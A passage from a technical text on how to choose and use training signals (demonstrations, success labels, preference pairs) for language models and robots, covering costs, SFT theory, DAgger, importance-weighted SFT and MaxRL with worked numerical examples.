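A policy can have a moderate average pass rate and still never solve some tasks. In *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026), one model writes messages that help another answer spatial questions. The researchers sampled four sets of messages per question and kept those that led to correct answers. At least one set succeeded for 68.8% of the questions in one group and 49.9% in a harder group. Fine-tuning on the successes raised accuracy from 35.1% to 42.4% in the easier group and left it at 25.9% in the harder one. If every question in the harder group had a 25.9% chance of success per attempt,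 about 70% would have been solved at least once in four attempts. The shortfall suggests that the policy solves some of these questions often and others almost never.

Success labels teach a weak policy less on longer tasks, because it succeeds less often. Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026), in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, study a learner that makes $T$ yes-or-no decisions and earns a reward only if all of them are right. If each is right with probability $P$, the pass rate is $P^T$. For six decisions, the pass rate is 1.6% when the learner guesses and 53% when each decision is 90% reliable. SFT corrects each decision separately and improves the learner immediately, whereas reinforcement learning makes little progress until successes become common. Some SFT beforehand shortens this slow period, and Patel and colleagues saw the same effect in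 OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model.

In their model, noisier demonstrations justify using a larger share of the computation for reinforcement learning. They add noise only to the supervised labels, so this conclusion assumes a perfect verifier.

### What the examples cost

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of office work, gives costs for expert work, grading and model attempts on long professional tasks. Experts reported taking 404 minutes per task on average, worth $361 at median wages. Graders who ranked finished work took 109 minutes, worth $86. Based on the published ratios, a GPT-5 attempt took about 4.5 minutes and cost $0.76. OpenAI collected these figures to evaluate models, but producing training data would involve much the same work.

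On these figures, comparing two GPT-5 attempts costs about $88, a quarter of the $361 price of a demonstration. If a program can check the result at negligible cost, $361 buys about 474 labelled attempts. On average, a success costs as much as a labelled attempt divided by the pass rate. A success is therefore cheaper than a demonstration if the pass rate is above about 0.2% with a program as verifier, or above 24% with an expert at about $87 per attempt. Both thresholds assume that the policy's success is as good an example as the expert's, which isn't true of the clumsy response b.

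*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, notes that GDPval's savings estimates assume perfect review, but GDPval's expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that all judges err independently and at the same rate, each is wrong about 18% of the time, and one comparison gives at most a third of a bit of information. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, so it may be a reasonable substitute where expert comparisons are too expensive.

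Comparisons have less of a price advantage over demonstrations when the responses are short. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) cite earlier estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human demonstration and $0.67 for a human preference. When they generated data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a preference $0.0011.

They then fine-tuned models over 1,000 times with different mixtures of demonstrations and preference pairs. Below 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, a higher share of preference pairs usually did better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, matched the performance of 20,000 examples, three-quarters of them demonstrations. But pairs alone worked poorly for mathematics, because the untrained model often answered without any reasoning steps. Spending under 10% of the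 budget on demonstrations largely fixed this. (Adding demonstrations to comparisons has also saved human time in Atari games.) The models had fewer than 10 billion parameters and learned from fixed sets of pairs, so the best mixture may differ for larger models or on-policy comparisons.

The computation per labelled attempt is harder to estimate because laboratories don't usually publish how many tokens an attempt takes, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) mentions attempts of hundreds of thousands of tokens for a single reward. Thinking Machines counts three times as many operations for training on a token as for generating it, so sampling an attempt and training on it takes only a third more operations than training on a demonstration of the same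 length. Most of the extra computation comes from how long the attempts are and how many are needed.

GDPval excludes physical work. A robot's attempt takes as long as the task, and a person may have to reset the scene afterwards, so labelled attempts are probably less economical in robotics.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Numerical rewards contain at least as much information as comparisons, since you can work out from the rewards which trajectory is better. But Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that, under certain assumptions, a developer can replace rewards with comparisons without collecting more attempts.

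The method places an interface between the judges and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a fixed reference trajectory and a set of reward functions that fit the judges' answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the interface checks whether the functions give nearly the same value for how much better it is than the reference. If they do, the interface returns that difference without consulting the judges. Otherwise, judges compare the two trajectories many times, and the interface calculates the difference from the win rate, for example with the Bradley-Terry model.

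Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here $d$ measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, $g$ is the reward error the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that links reward differences to preference probabilities. The formula doesn't depend on how many trajectories the algorithm tries, so judges needn't compare them all.

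The proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates, that the algorithm tolerates small errors, and that the developer knows the judges' curve, which must never go flat. A perfect judge's curve does go flat, and the earlier choice between a certain b and a gamble on a or c shows why that matters. A nearly flat curve also raises the bound. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.197 at a reward difference of 1 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so extending the range from 1 to 5 makes the bound nearly 900 times larger. The repeated comparisons must also be independent, but a person who sees the same pair twice will probably give the same answer, so a developer would need many judges per pair.

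If preferences run in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, no reward function fits them. For such cases, Wang and colleagues have two learners compete to find a policy that wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against any other policy. When judges look only at the final situation, the learner they prefer gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0. The preference then works like a success label, where success means beating the opponent's attempt.

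### When each signal is worth buying

The thresholds below are rough, and the one for expert checking depends on GDPval's prices.

| Situation | Signal to buy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The policy almost never succeeds | Demonstrations | At a 1% pass rate, eight attempts all fail 92% of the time |
| The budget covers fewer than about 1,000 examples | Demonstrations | They beat mixtures with preference pairs in small-budget tests |
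| The pass rate is moderate and a program can check results | Success labels | Each gives close to one bit for the price of an attempt |
| Only an expert can check a long task | Demonstrations below a pass rate of about 25%; comparisons or success labels above it | Checking many failures costs more than doing the task once |
| Quality is a matter of judgement and the budget covers thousands of examples | Some demonstrations, then mostly preference pairs | Demonstrations establish the form of the response, and pairs then improve it at lower cost |
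| Nearly every attempt succeeds but quality varies | Preference pairs | Almost every success label is 1, and labels can't rank successes |
| Demonstrations contain many errors but the verifier is reliable | Success labels, after a short start on demonstrations | SFT copies the errors, while labels can count against them |

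## Training on demonstrations

A developer who has bought demonstrations usually trains on them with SFT, which makes the expert's actions more likely. The loss adds up the negative log-probability of every action in every demonstration:

$$L(\pi)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)$$

Here $i$ indexes the $n$ demonstrations and $t$ indexes the $T$ steps in each. In the 2.5-hours example, the policy assigns a probability of 0.10 to response a, so one demonstration of that response has a loss of −ln 0.10 = 2.30. Raising the probability to 0.50 lowers the loss to 0.69.

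With many demonstrations, the average loss splits into two parts. If $p(y)$ is how often experts give response $y$, then

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log\pi(y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)+\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the experts' responses, which training can't change. The second is the KL divergence from the experts' distribution to the policy's, so minimizing the SFT loss means minimizing this divergence. Suppose experts write a 80% of the time and b 20% of the time, while the policy writes a 10% of the time and b 20% of the time. The entropy is 0.50, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 1.66, and the loss is 2.16. The loss reaches its minimum of 0.50 when the policy writes a and b as often as the experts do.

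The order of the two distributions matters. With the experts first, the divergence is infinite if the policy rules out a response that some expert writes, so SFT pushes the policy to cover everything experts do, including their mistakes. With the policy first, the divergence would be infinite in this example, because the policy sometimes writes c and d and the experts never do. (Researchers also read the SFT loss as a lower bound on success and as a kind of policy gradient.)

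### Compounding error and DAgger

A policy trained with SFT can get into situations the expert never reached, as when Barto and Dietterich's car leaves the road. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations, and each of the $T$ steps has a cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the policy's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) attributes the $T^2$ to compounding errors. A mistake can lead to unfamiliar situations, where the policy may keep making mistakes until the end. The first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and it can increase the cost of up to $T$ steps.

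On some tasks, total error does grow this fast. Suppose the car steers correctly 99.99% of the time while on the road but never recovers after an error. On a trip of 1,000 steps, it has a 9.5% chance of leaving the road and spends an average of 48 steps off it. On a trip of 10,000 steps, the average is about 3,700 steps. If the car recovered immediately from every error, the averages would be 0.1 and 1.

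Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on the whole dataset, and repeat from step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The training data now include the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to.

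If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, it takes on average at most $uT\epsilon$ more bad steps than the expert, where $u$ is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If an expert could always bring the car back with five bad steps, the bound for the 1,000-step trip would be 5 × 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5. If one error could send the car over a cliff, $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the guarantee would be no better than before. In tests on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than earlier methods.

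DAgger's drawback is that the expert has to stay available during training. Physical Intelligence's operator corrections serve much the same purpose, but the operator takes control of the robot instead of labelling what the policy does.

### When longer tasks do not need more demonstrations

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that SFT can avoid the quadratic growth without any further help from the expert. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected reward that the policy loses relative to the expert is at most

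$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear. If the reward is a success label, $R$ is 1. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta=0.05$, the policy's success rate is at most 8.5 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand.

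This independence from length depends on three conditions. The total reward must stay bounded as the task gets longer. The policy must share parameters across steps, as language models do, so that the set of candidate policies doesn't grow with the length of the task. The expert's policy must also be in that set. The table shows how the bound changes with the first two conditions for a fixed number of demonstrations.

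| Reward | Shared parameters | Separate parameters for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded total | Doesn't depend on $T$ | Grows with $T$ |
| Up to 1 per step | Grows with $T$ | Grows with $T^2$ |

The proof relies on the expert and the policy behaving identically until they first disagree, which makes the chance of a disagreement at some point in an attempt the same whichever one is acting. If they never disagree, the policy earns what the expert would have earned, and otherwise it loses at most $R$. On the car's 1,000-step trip, that chance is 9.5%, so if the whole trip is worth 1 point, the car loses at most 0.095 points on average.

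The two bounds are compatible because Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations. A demonstration that is ten times as long contains about ten times as many steering decisions to learn from, so the error rate per step will often be lower.

Foster and colleagues also prove that when a policy shares parameters across steps, no bound better than SFT's can hold for every set of candidate policies, even if the learner queries the expert during training. DAgger can still help in some cases, such as when the expert's first action is hard to imitate but a wrong first action is easy to correct.

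The third condition probably fails most often in practice. The network may be too small to represent the expert's policy, or the expert may use information that the policy doesn't receive. Under one common measure of this mismatch, the resulting loss again grows with the length of the task. Learning is also slower when experts vary their actions, and halving the loss can then take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

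Foster and colleagues found that longer tasks didn't significantly increase the imitator's loss in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. The loss did grow with length when a network had to close strings of brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings requiring a more complex expert policy. The experts in these tests were neural networks, and each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so the third condition held by design, which isn't guaranteed with human experts.

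### Inferring a reward and then optimizing it

Developers can also get a policy through inverse reinforcement learning, by training it to optimize the inferred reward. The maximum-entropy version, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, solves

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-H(\pi)-\psi(r)$$

The first two terms are the expected total rewards of the expert and the policy, $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, and $\psi$ is a penalty that discourages extreme reward functions. Training searches for a reward function under which the expert earns as much more than the policy as possible, and for a policy that closes this gap while staying as random as it can. At the solution, the policy visits the same situations and takes the same actions as often as the expert does. Ho and Ermon's adversarial imitation method (2016) does this with neural networks.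 One network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning to get a high score from that network.

This procedure gives the same result as SFT when there is a single question and the reward function is unrestricted. If experts write answer a 80% of the time and answer b 20%, the inferred reward for a is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than for b. The policy that maximizes this reward plus entropy also writes a 80% of the time and b 20%.

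Inferring a reward from demonstrations has an advantage in tasks with many steps, because the policy tries out its own actions during training. If the inferred reward is higher on the road than off it, a driving policy can learn to steer back onto the road without an expert labeling its mistakes. Foster and colleagues cite earlier proofs that such practice can reduce the effect of task length.

### The token-level reward in SFT

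Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, argue that SFT on a language model is already a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They compare it with inverse soft Q-learning, which fits a function $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect (including a bonus for randomness) from writing token $a$ after text $s$ and then continuing well. Two more quantities follow from $Q$. The value of a situation is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the policy is given by $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$. The method maximizes the average over demonstrations of

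$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)$$

Replacing $Q(s_t,a_t)$ with $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)$ gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big]-V(s_0)$$

In the second sum, everything cancels except $V(s_0)-V(s_T)$. $V(s_T)$ is 0 and the last term removes $V(s_0)$, so only the log-probabilities remain, and maximizing them is SFT. The proof assumes that there is no discount, that $\psi$ adds no further penalty, and that each new state is the old text plus the new token.

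The same definitions give $\log\pi(a\mid s)=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$, where $s'$ is the text after the new token. The right-hand side is the reward plus the potential shaping from the cup example, with $V$ as the potential. A developer can therefore use the log-probabilities of an SFT model as rewards for individual tokens.

This reward contains no information about the experts that isn't already in the policy. Optimizing it with the matching entropy bonus would produce the same policy. Li and colleagues get a different result by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT. A token then has a positive reward if the second half of training made it more likely. Reinforcement learning on this reward seems to push the policy further in the direction SFT was already moving it.

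To test the reward, they fine-tuned four base models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, and then ran reinforcement learning on the same prompts. GPT-4o compared the new models' responses with those of the SFT models. The new models won 55% to 67% of the comparisons on three sets of prompts, with ties counted as half a win. On MT-Bench, a test scored from 1 to 10, they gained 0.22 to 0.46 points.

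When the whole reward was given at the end of each response, Mistral 7B's win rates were 47% to 50%, compared with 59% to 61% with token-level rewards. For Gemma 3 4B the difference was only one or two points. Without the halfway checkpoint, win rates across the four models were between 40% and 51%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so the raw reward favours short responses.

The win rates measure general quality as judged by a language model, so they don't establish that the reward can locate errors. The evidence that it can is a single example. Li and colleagues changed an overtime rate in a correct answer from 1.2 to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward.

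### Questions with many correct answers

SFT trains a policy to match everything about how experts respond, but a user usually needs only one good answer. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that a mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation. Foster and colleagues' guarantee is useful only if the expert's way of choosing among correct solutions belongs to a fairly small set of policies. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small set of candidate reward functions, and they let the expert choose among correct answers in any way. They prove that their assumption is weaker when the expert always gives a best answer.

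Maximizing likelihood can fail under this assumption. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules: a strict rule that accepts only 0 and a lenient rule that accepts both. The strict rule is the true one, so every demonstration is a 0. A policy that answers 0 to the training questions and 1 to all others fits the demonstrations perfectly, and the lenient rule allows it. If almost all test questions are new, this policy is almost always wrong. A real network would probably learn to answer 0 everywhere, but both policies give the demonstrations the same likelihood.

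Joshi and colleagues also consider policies that give equal probability to every answer a rule accepts. Maximum likelihood can fail with these policies too. Suppose the true rule accepts eleven answers, a false rule accepts ten, and the only answer they share is the one the expert always gives. Each demonstration has a likelihood of 1/10 under the false rule and 1/11 under the true rule, so maximum likelihood selects the false rule. The resulting policy is right 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it is trained on.

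Their alternative resembles a method that Syed and Schapire published in 2007. It gives every candidate rule a weight of 1 and then goes through the demonstrations one at a time:

1. For each question, choose the answer whose accepting rules have the largest total weight.
2. Look at the expert's answer, and discard every rule that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of every rule that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the chosen one.

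In both examples above, this method gives the expert's answer, because both rules accept it. The learner gets no feedback on its own answers, but with $N$ candidate rules it makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, or nine if $N$ is 1,000. The total weight starts at $N$ and never rises, since the rules that accept the learner's answer weigh at least as much as those that accept the expert's. The true rule's weight doubles with every mistake, so after $M$ mistakes it is $2^M$, which can't be more than $N$.

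For experts who sometimes give poor answers, Joshi and colleagues lower a rule's weight instead of discarding the rule. The learner may then need a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's average reward, compared with $1/\epsilon$ for a perfect expert.

*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) shows that the slower rate disappears if the learner can return two or more responses and is scored on the best one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the expert gives the right one 52% of the time. To come within one percentage point of the expert, a learner that returns one answer has to work out which answer is more common, which takes on the order of 10,000 demonstrations. A learner that returns both answers needs no demonstrations, because one of the two is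 always right.

Returning $k$ responses also reduces the part of the requirement that depends on the number of candidate rules, from $\log N$ to $\log N/\log k$. That part is a fifth as large with 32 responses as with two. This reduction can disappear if a single policy has to match the expert under every candidate rule at once, but the $1/\epsilon$ rate remains.

The comparison favors the learner because it sets the best of several responses from the learner against a single response from the expert. Somebody also has to identify the best response, so the learner needs something like a success label when it is in use. Both methods require a list of candidate rules and a search over possible answers, so they are hard to apply to a large language model in their current form.

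### Turning demonstrations into preference pairs

The SPIN method (Chen et al., 2024) makes preference pairs out of demonstrations by treating the expert's response as preferred and a response sampled from the policy as rejected. This adds the assumption that the expert's response is better. If an expert writes b, the clumsy answer, and the policy samples a, the pair marks the worse response as preferred.

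Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that a linear form of SPIN has the same expected gradient as SFT. The linear loss raises the log-probability of the expert's response and lowers that of the sampled response by the same weight. Its expected gradient, and the value of the second term, are

$$g=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{expert}}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]$$

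$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\sum_y\pi(y)\frac{\nabla\pi(y)}{\pi(y)}=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

Only the first term, the SFT gradient, is left. The four-response example gives the same result. If the policy computes its probabilities from one adjustable score per response, penalizing response a, which the policy samples 10% of the time, changes a's score by −0.9. Penalizing any other response changes a's score by +0.1. The average change is 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

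The cancellation requires samples from the policy being updated, and it holds only on average, so the samples add noise to any single batch. It also doesn't hold for DPO's logistic loss, which gives less weight to pairs the policy already separates well. In practice, SPIN can do somewhat better than SFT. In Li and colleagues' tests, models trained with SPIN won between 51% and 59% of comparisons with the SFT models.

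### How failures show

A policy that imitates its experts perfectly also reproduces any mistakes they make. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss does not reveal these mistakes, because it is lowest when the policy makes each one as often as the experts do. A developer who has a verifier can run it on the demonstrations before training to look for errors.

The policy can also learn the experts' style without their accuracy. Suppose the correctness of a 500-token answer depends on one digit, and the policy has learned the wording perfectly but gets the digit right only half the time. Learning the digit would double the pass rate from 50% to 100%, but it would lower the answer's total loss by only 0.69, or about 0.0014 per token. Average loss is therefore a poor measure of correctness, and developers need to check complete responses sampled from the policy.

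If success falls on longer tasks while the policy still predicts the expert's next action well, drift is a likely cause. This isn't conclusive, because length can have other effects, as the bracket experiment showed. A more direct test is to have the policy finish some attempts from the expert's halfway point and others from its own. If it does much better from the expert's, its earlier actions are probably taking it into situations it can't handle. DAgger's corrections can help with that, but they come from the same expert, so they won't fix mistakes the expert also makes.

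## Training on success labels as a supervised problem

A success label can mark an expert's mistake as a failure, but it doesn't give the policy a response to copy, so the policy has to generate its own. Fine-tuning on the successful attempts is nearly the same procedure as reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

### REINFORCE as imitation of successes

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show the connection using REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. If $R(y)$ is the label of response $y$, the pass rate is $p=\sum_y\pi(y)R(y)$, and its gradient is

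$$\nabla p=\sum_y R(y)\nabla\pi(y)=\sum_y\pi(y)R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The middle step uses $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$. REINFORCE estimates the last expression by sampling responses and multiplying the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward. A failure has a reward of 0 and adds nothing. A success has a reward of 1 and adds exactly the gradient that SFT would use if the response were a demonstration. On average, then,

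$$\nabla p=p\times\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid y\text{ succeeds}\big]$$

In the 2.5-hours example, the policy writes answer a 10% of the time and answer b 20%, so one-third of its successes are a and two-thirds are b. Suppose again that the policy has one adjustable score per response. SFT on the successes changes the scores of a, b, c and d by +0.233, +0.467, −0.5 and −0.2. REINFORCE changes them by 0.3 times as much, or +0.07, +0.14, −0.15 and −0.06. The wrong answers c and d become less likely even though neither appears in the data, because the four probabilities must add up to 1.

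Engineers usually subtract the average reward before multiplying, so that the update directly lowers the probability of failures. This doesn't change the expected update, for the same reason that the rejected samples cancelled in the linear form of SPIN, but it makes the update from any one batch less noisy.

The two procedures agree only at the policy that produced the attempts, because REINFORCE samples new ones after each update.

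Dayan and Hinton (1997) described reinforcement learning as repeatedly weighting the policy's attempts by their rewards and then fitting the policy to the weighted attempts. Peters and Schaal applied this to robot control in 2007 under the name reward-weighted regression. With 0/1 rewards, weighting is the same as discarding the failures, which language-model developers call rejection sampling. If the example policy could fit its successes perfectly, one round would set the probability of a to 1/3 and of b to 2/3, raising the pass rate from 30% to 100%.

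### A lower bound on the pass rate

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use an older inequality to say what SFT on successes guarantees. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that produced the attempts and $p_0$ its pass rate. The new policy's pass rate is

$$p=\sum_y\pi_0(y)R(y)\,u(y),\qquad u(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

For any positive number, $u\ge 1+\log u$, and the two sides are equal only at $u=1$. Substituting the right-hand side gives

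$$p\;\ge\;\sum_y\pi_0(y)R(y)\log\pi(y)+\text{constant}$$

The sum is $p_0$ times the average log-probability of the successes, which is what SFT maximizes. So SFT on filtered attempts raises a lower bound on the pass rate. The derivation assumes that the new policy never produces any output that had zero probability under $\pi_0$.

At the start, $u$ is 1 for every response, and the floor equals the true pass rate of 0.30. After the policy has fitted its successes, $u$ is 1/0.3 = 3.33 for both a and b. The true pass rate is now 1, but the floor is only 0.3 × (1 + ln 3.33) = 0.66. The guarantee is weakest for policies that start with low pass rates, which have the most to gain. After fitting its successes, a policy that started at 1% has a floor of 0.056, while one that started at 90% has a floor of 0.995.

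A loose bound does no harm in this example, because the policy that maximizes it also has a perfect pass rate, but it can do harm when success depends partly on chance. Qin and Springenberg consider a machine with two levers, where the left lever wins half the time and the right lever always wins. A policy that pulls each lever half the time succeeds twice as often with the right lever, so SFT on its successes gives a policy that still pulls the left lever a third of the time. The new policy wins 5/6 of the time, which is better than the original 3/4 but worse than always pulling the right lever.

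### Tightening the bound with importance weights

Qin and Springenberg tighten the lower bound by comparing the policy with an auxiliary distribution $q$ that follows it during training, instead of with the fixed $\pi_0$. Their method, importance-weighted SFT, weights each success by $q(y)/\pi_0(y)$ in the SFT loss. In the 2.5-hours example, suppose $q$ assigns probability 0.2 to a and 0.4 to b. The lower bound for the perfect policy then rises from 0.66 to 0.6 × (1 + ln(1/0.6)) = 0.91. If $q$ equals the policy, the bound equals the true pass rate and its gradient is the REINFORCE gradient, computed from old data.

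In the two-lever example, the weights have the same effect as sampling again. After the first round, the policy pulls left 1/3 of the time and right 2/3, compared with 1/2 each in the data, so the weights are 2/3 for a left success and 4/3 for a right one. Fitting the weighted successes gives a policy that pulls left 1/5 of the time and right 4/5. The next round gives 1/9 and 8/9, and with more rounds the policy approaches always pulling right.

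A few responses can dominate training because the weight of a long response is a product over its tokens. If $q$ makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145. Qin and Springenberg limit the weights by clipping or smoothing them.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions that an earlier project had selected for quality. The model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 64.1% against 60.6%. Scores on MATH500 differed little. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because the competition has 30 problems a year and the gain amounts to three of them. The solutions came from Gemini, whose probabilities they couldn't obtain, so they used the starting Qwen model as a stand-in for $\pi_0$.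 *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) used the method as a baseline and found that its own alternative eventually did better.

Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned a robot policy on a few good trajectories in a simulated kitchen. It scored 45.6 with plain supervised fine-tuning (SFT), 58.2 when they sampled better trajectories more often, and 61.8 when they added importance weights. A policy trained on all the complete trajectories scored 62.5. On simulated walking tasks with mixed-quality data, the weighted method did better than plain SFT but worse than CQL, an established offline reinforcement learning method.

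Weights that depend on the current policy can also make it worse. Dynamic fine-tuning, a related method, weights each demonstration by the policy's current probability of writing it. If the data contain one example of response A for every two of response B, and the policy is already twice as likely to write B, the effective ratio becomes one to four. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) argue in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that this feedback makes the policy concentrate on fewer and fewer examples. After training on 10,000 medical questions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 29.2 with dynamic fine-tuning and 33.4 with ordinary SFT, compared with 31.4 before training. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the original model raised dynamic fine-tuning's score to 42.0. On mathematics, however, dynamic fine-tuning beat SFT without the penalty, scoring 27.8 against 16.7 with Qwen2.5-7B.

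*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that training only on successes gives an objective with an upper limit, whereas pushing down the probability of old failures can go on indefinitely and ruin the model. But training only on successes keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data, so the developer has to sample again sooner.

### Maximizing the logarithm of the pass rate

With several tasks, a developer also has to decide how much each one should count. REINFORCE maximizes the average pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) proposes maximizing the average logarithm of the pass rate instead, because supervised learning would do the same if "correct" were the target for each task. The method is called MaxRL.

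The logarithm can be written as a sum over repeated attempts:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ independent attempts all fail. One minus this probability is called pass@k, the chance that at least one of the $k$ attempts succeeds. At a pass rate of 30%, the first three terms are −0.700, −0.245 and −0.114, and the full sum is −1.204. The gradient is

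$$\nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms reward the policy for solving a task within two, three or a hundred attempts, and they matter most when successes are rare.

We can't estimate infinitely many terms from a few attempts, but MaxRL, a small change to REINFORCE, estimates the first $N$ terms from $N$ attempts. REINFORCE adds up the gradients of the successes and divides by $N$. MaxRL divides by the number of successes, $K$, and skips the task if there are none. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of 1/8 in REINFORCE and 1/2 in MaxRL. If only one succeeds, its weight is still 1/8 in REINFORCE but rises to 1 in MaxRL.

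The estimator's average follows from two facts. When at least one attempt succeeds, the average gradient of the successes has the expected value $\nabla\log p$, or $\nabla p/p$. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The expected update is therefore

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

More attempts per task make the gradient estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but in MaxRL they also move the objective closer to the full logarithm of the success probability.

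The factor in front of $\nabla p$ is a task's weight. It allows a comparison with GRPO, a widely used method that takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average reward of its group of attempts, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

| Pass rate | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, eight attempts | Full log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 7.7 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10 |
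| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The GRPO column assumes large groups. GRPO gives as much weight to a task the policy nearly always solves as to one it nearly always fails, whereas MaxRL's weight falls steadily as the pass rate rises. The version of MaxRL that Tajwar and colleagues recommend also subtracts the average reward, which removes one term from the sum, so its weight at a 1% pass rate is 6.8 rather than 7.7.

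The first test of MaxRL was on image classification, where exact maximum likelihood can be computed for comparison. A network received a reward of 1 for naming the right ImageNet category and 0 otherwise. Since there are 1,000 categories, a random guess is right 0.1% of the time. REINFORCE made almost no progress even with many attempts per image, while MaxRL came close to ordinary supervised training as the number of attempts increased.

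On a million computer-generated mazes, a small network trained using MaxRL with four attempts per maze did better than one trained with 128 attempts using RLOO, a variant of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. GRPO with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 16. When a 360-million-parameter language model trained repeatedly on the GSM8K problems, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL was slower at first but overtook them after about 30 passes and was still improving at the end.

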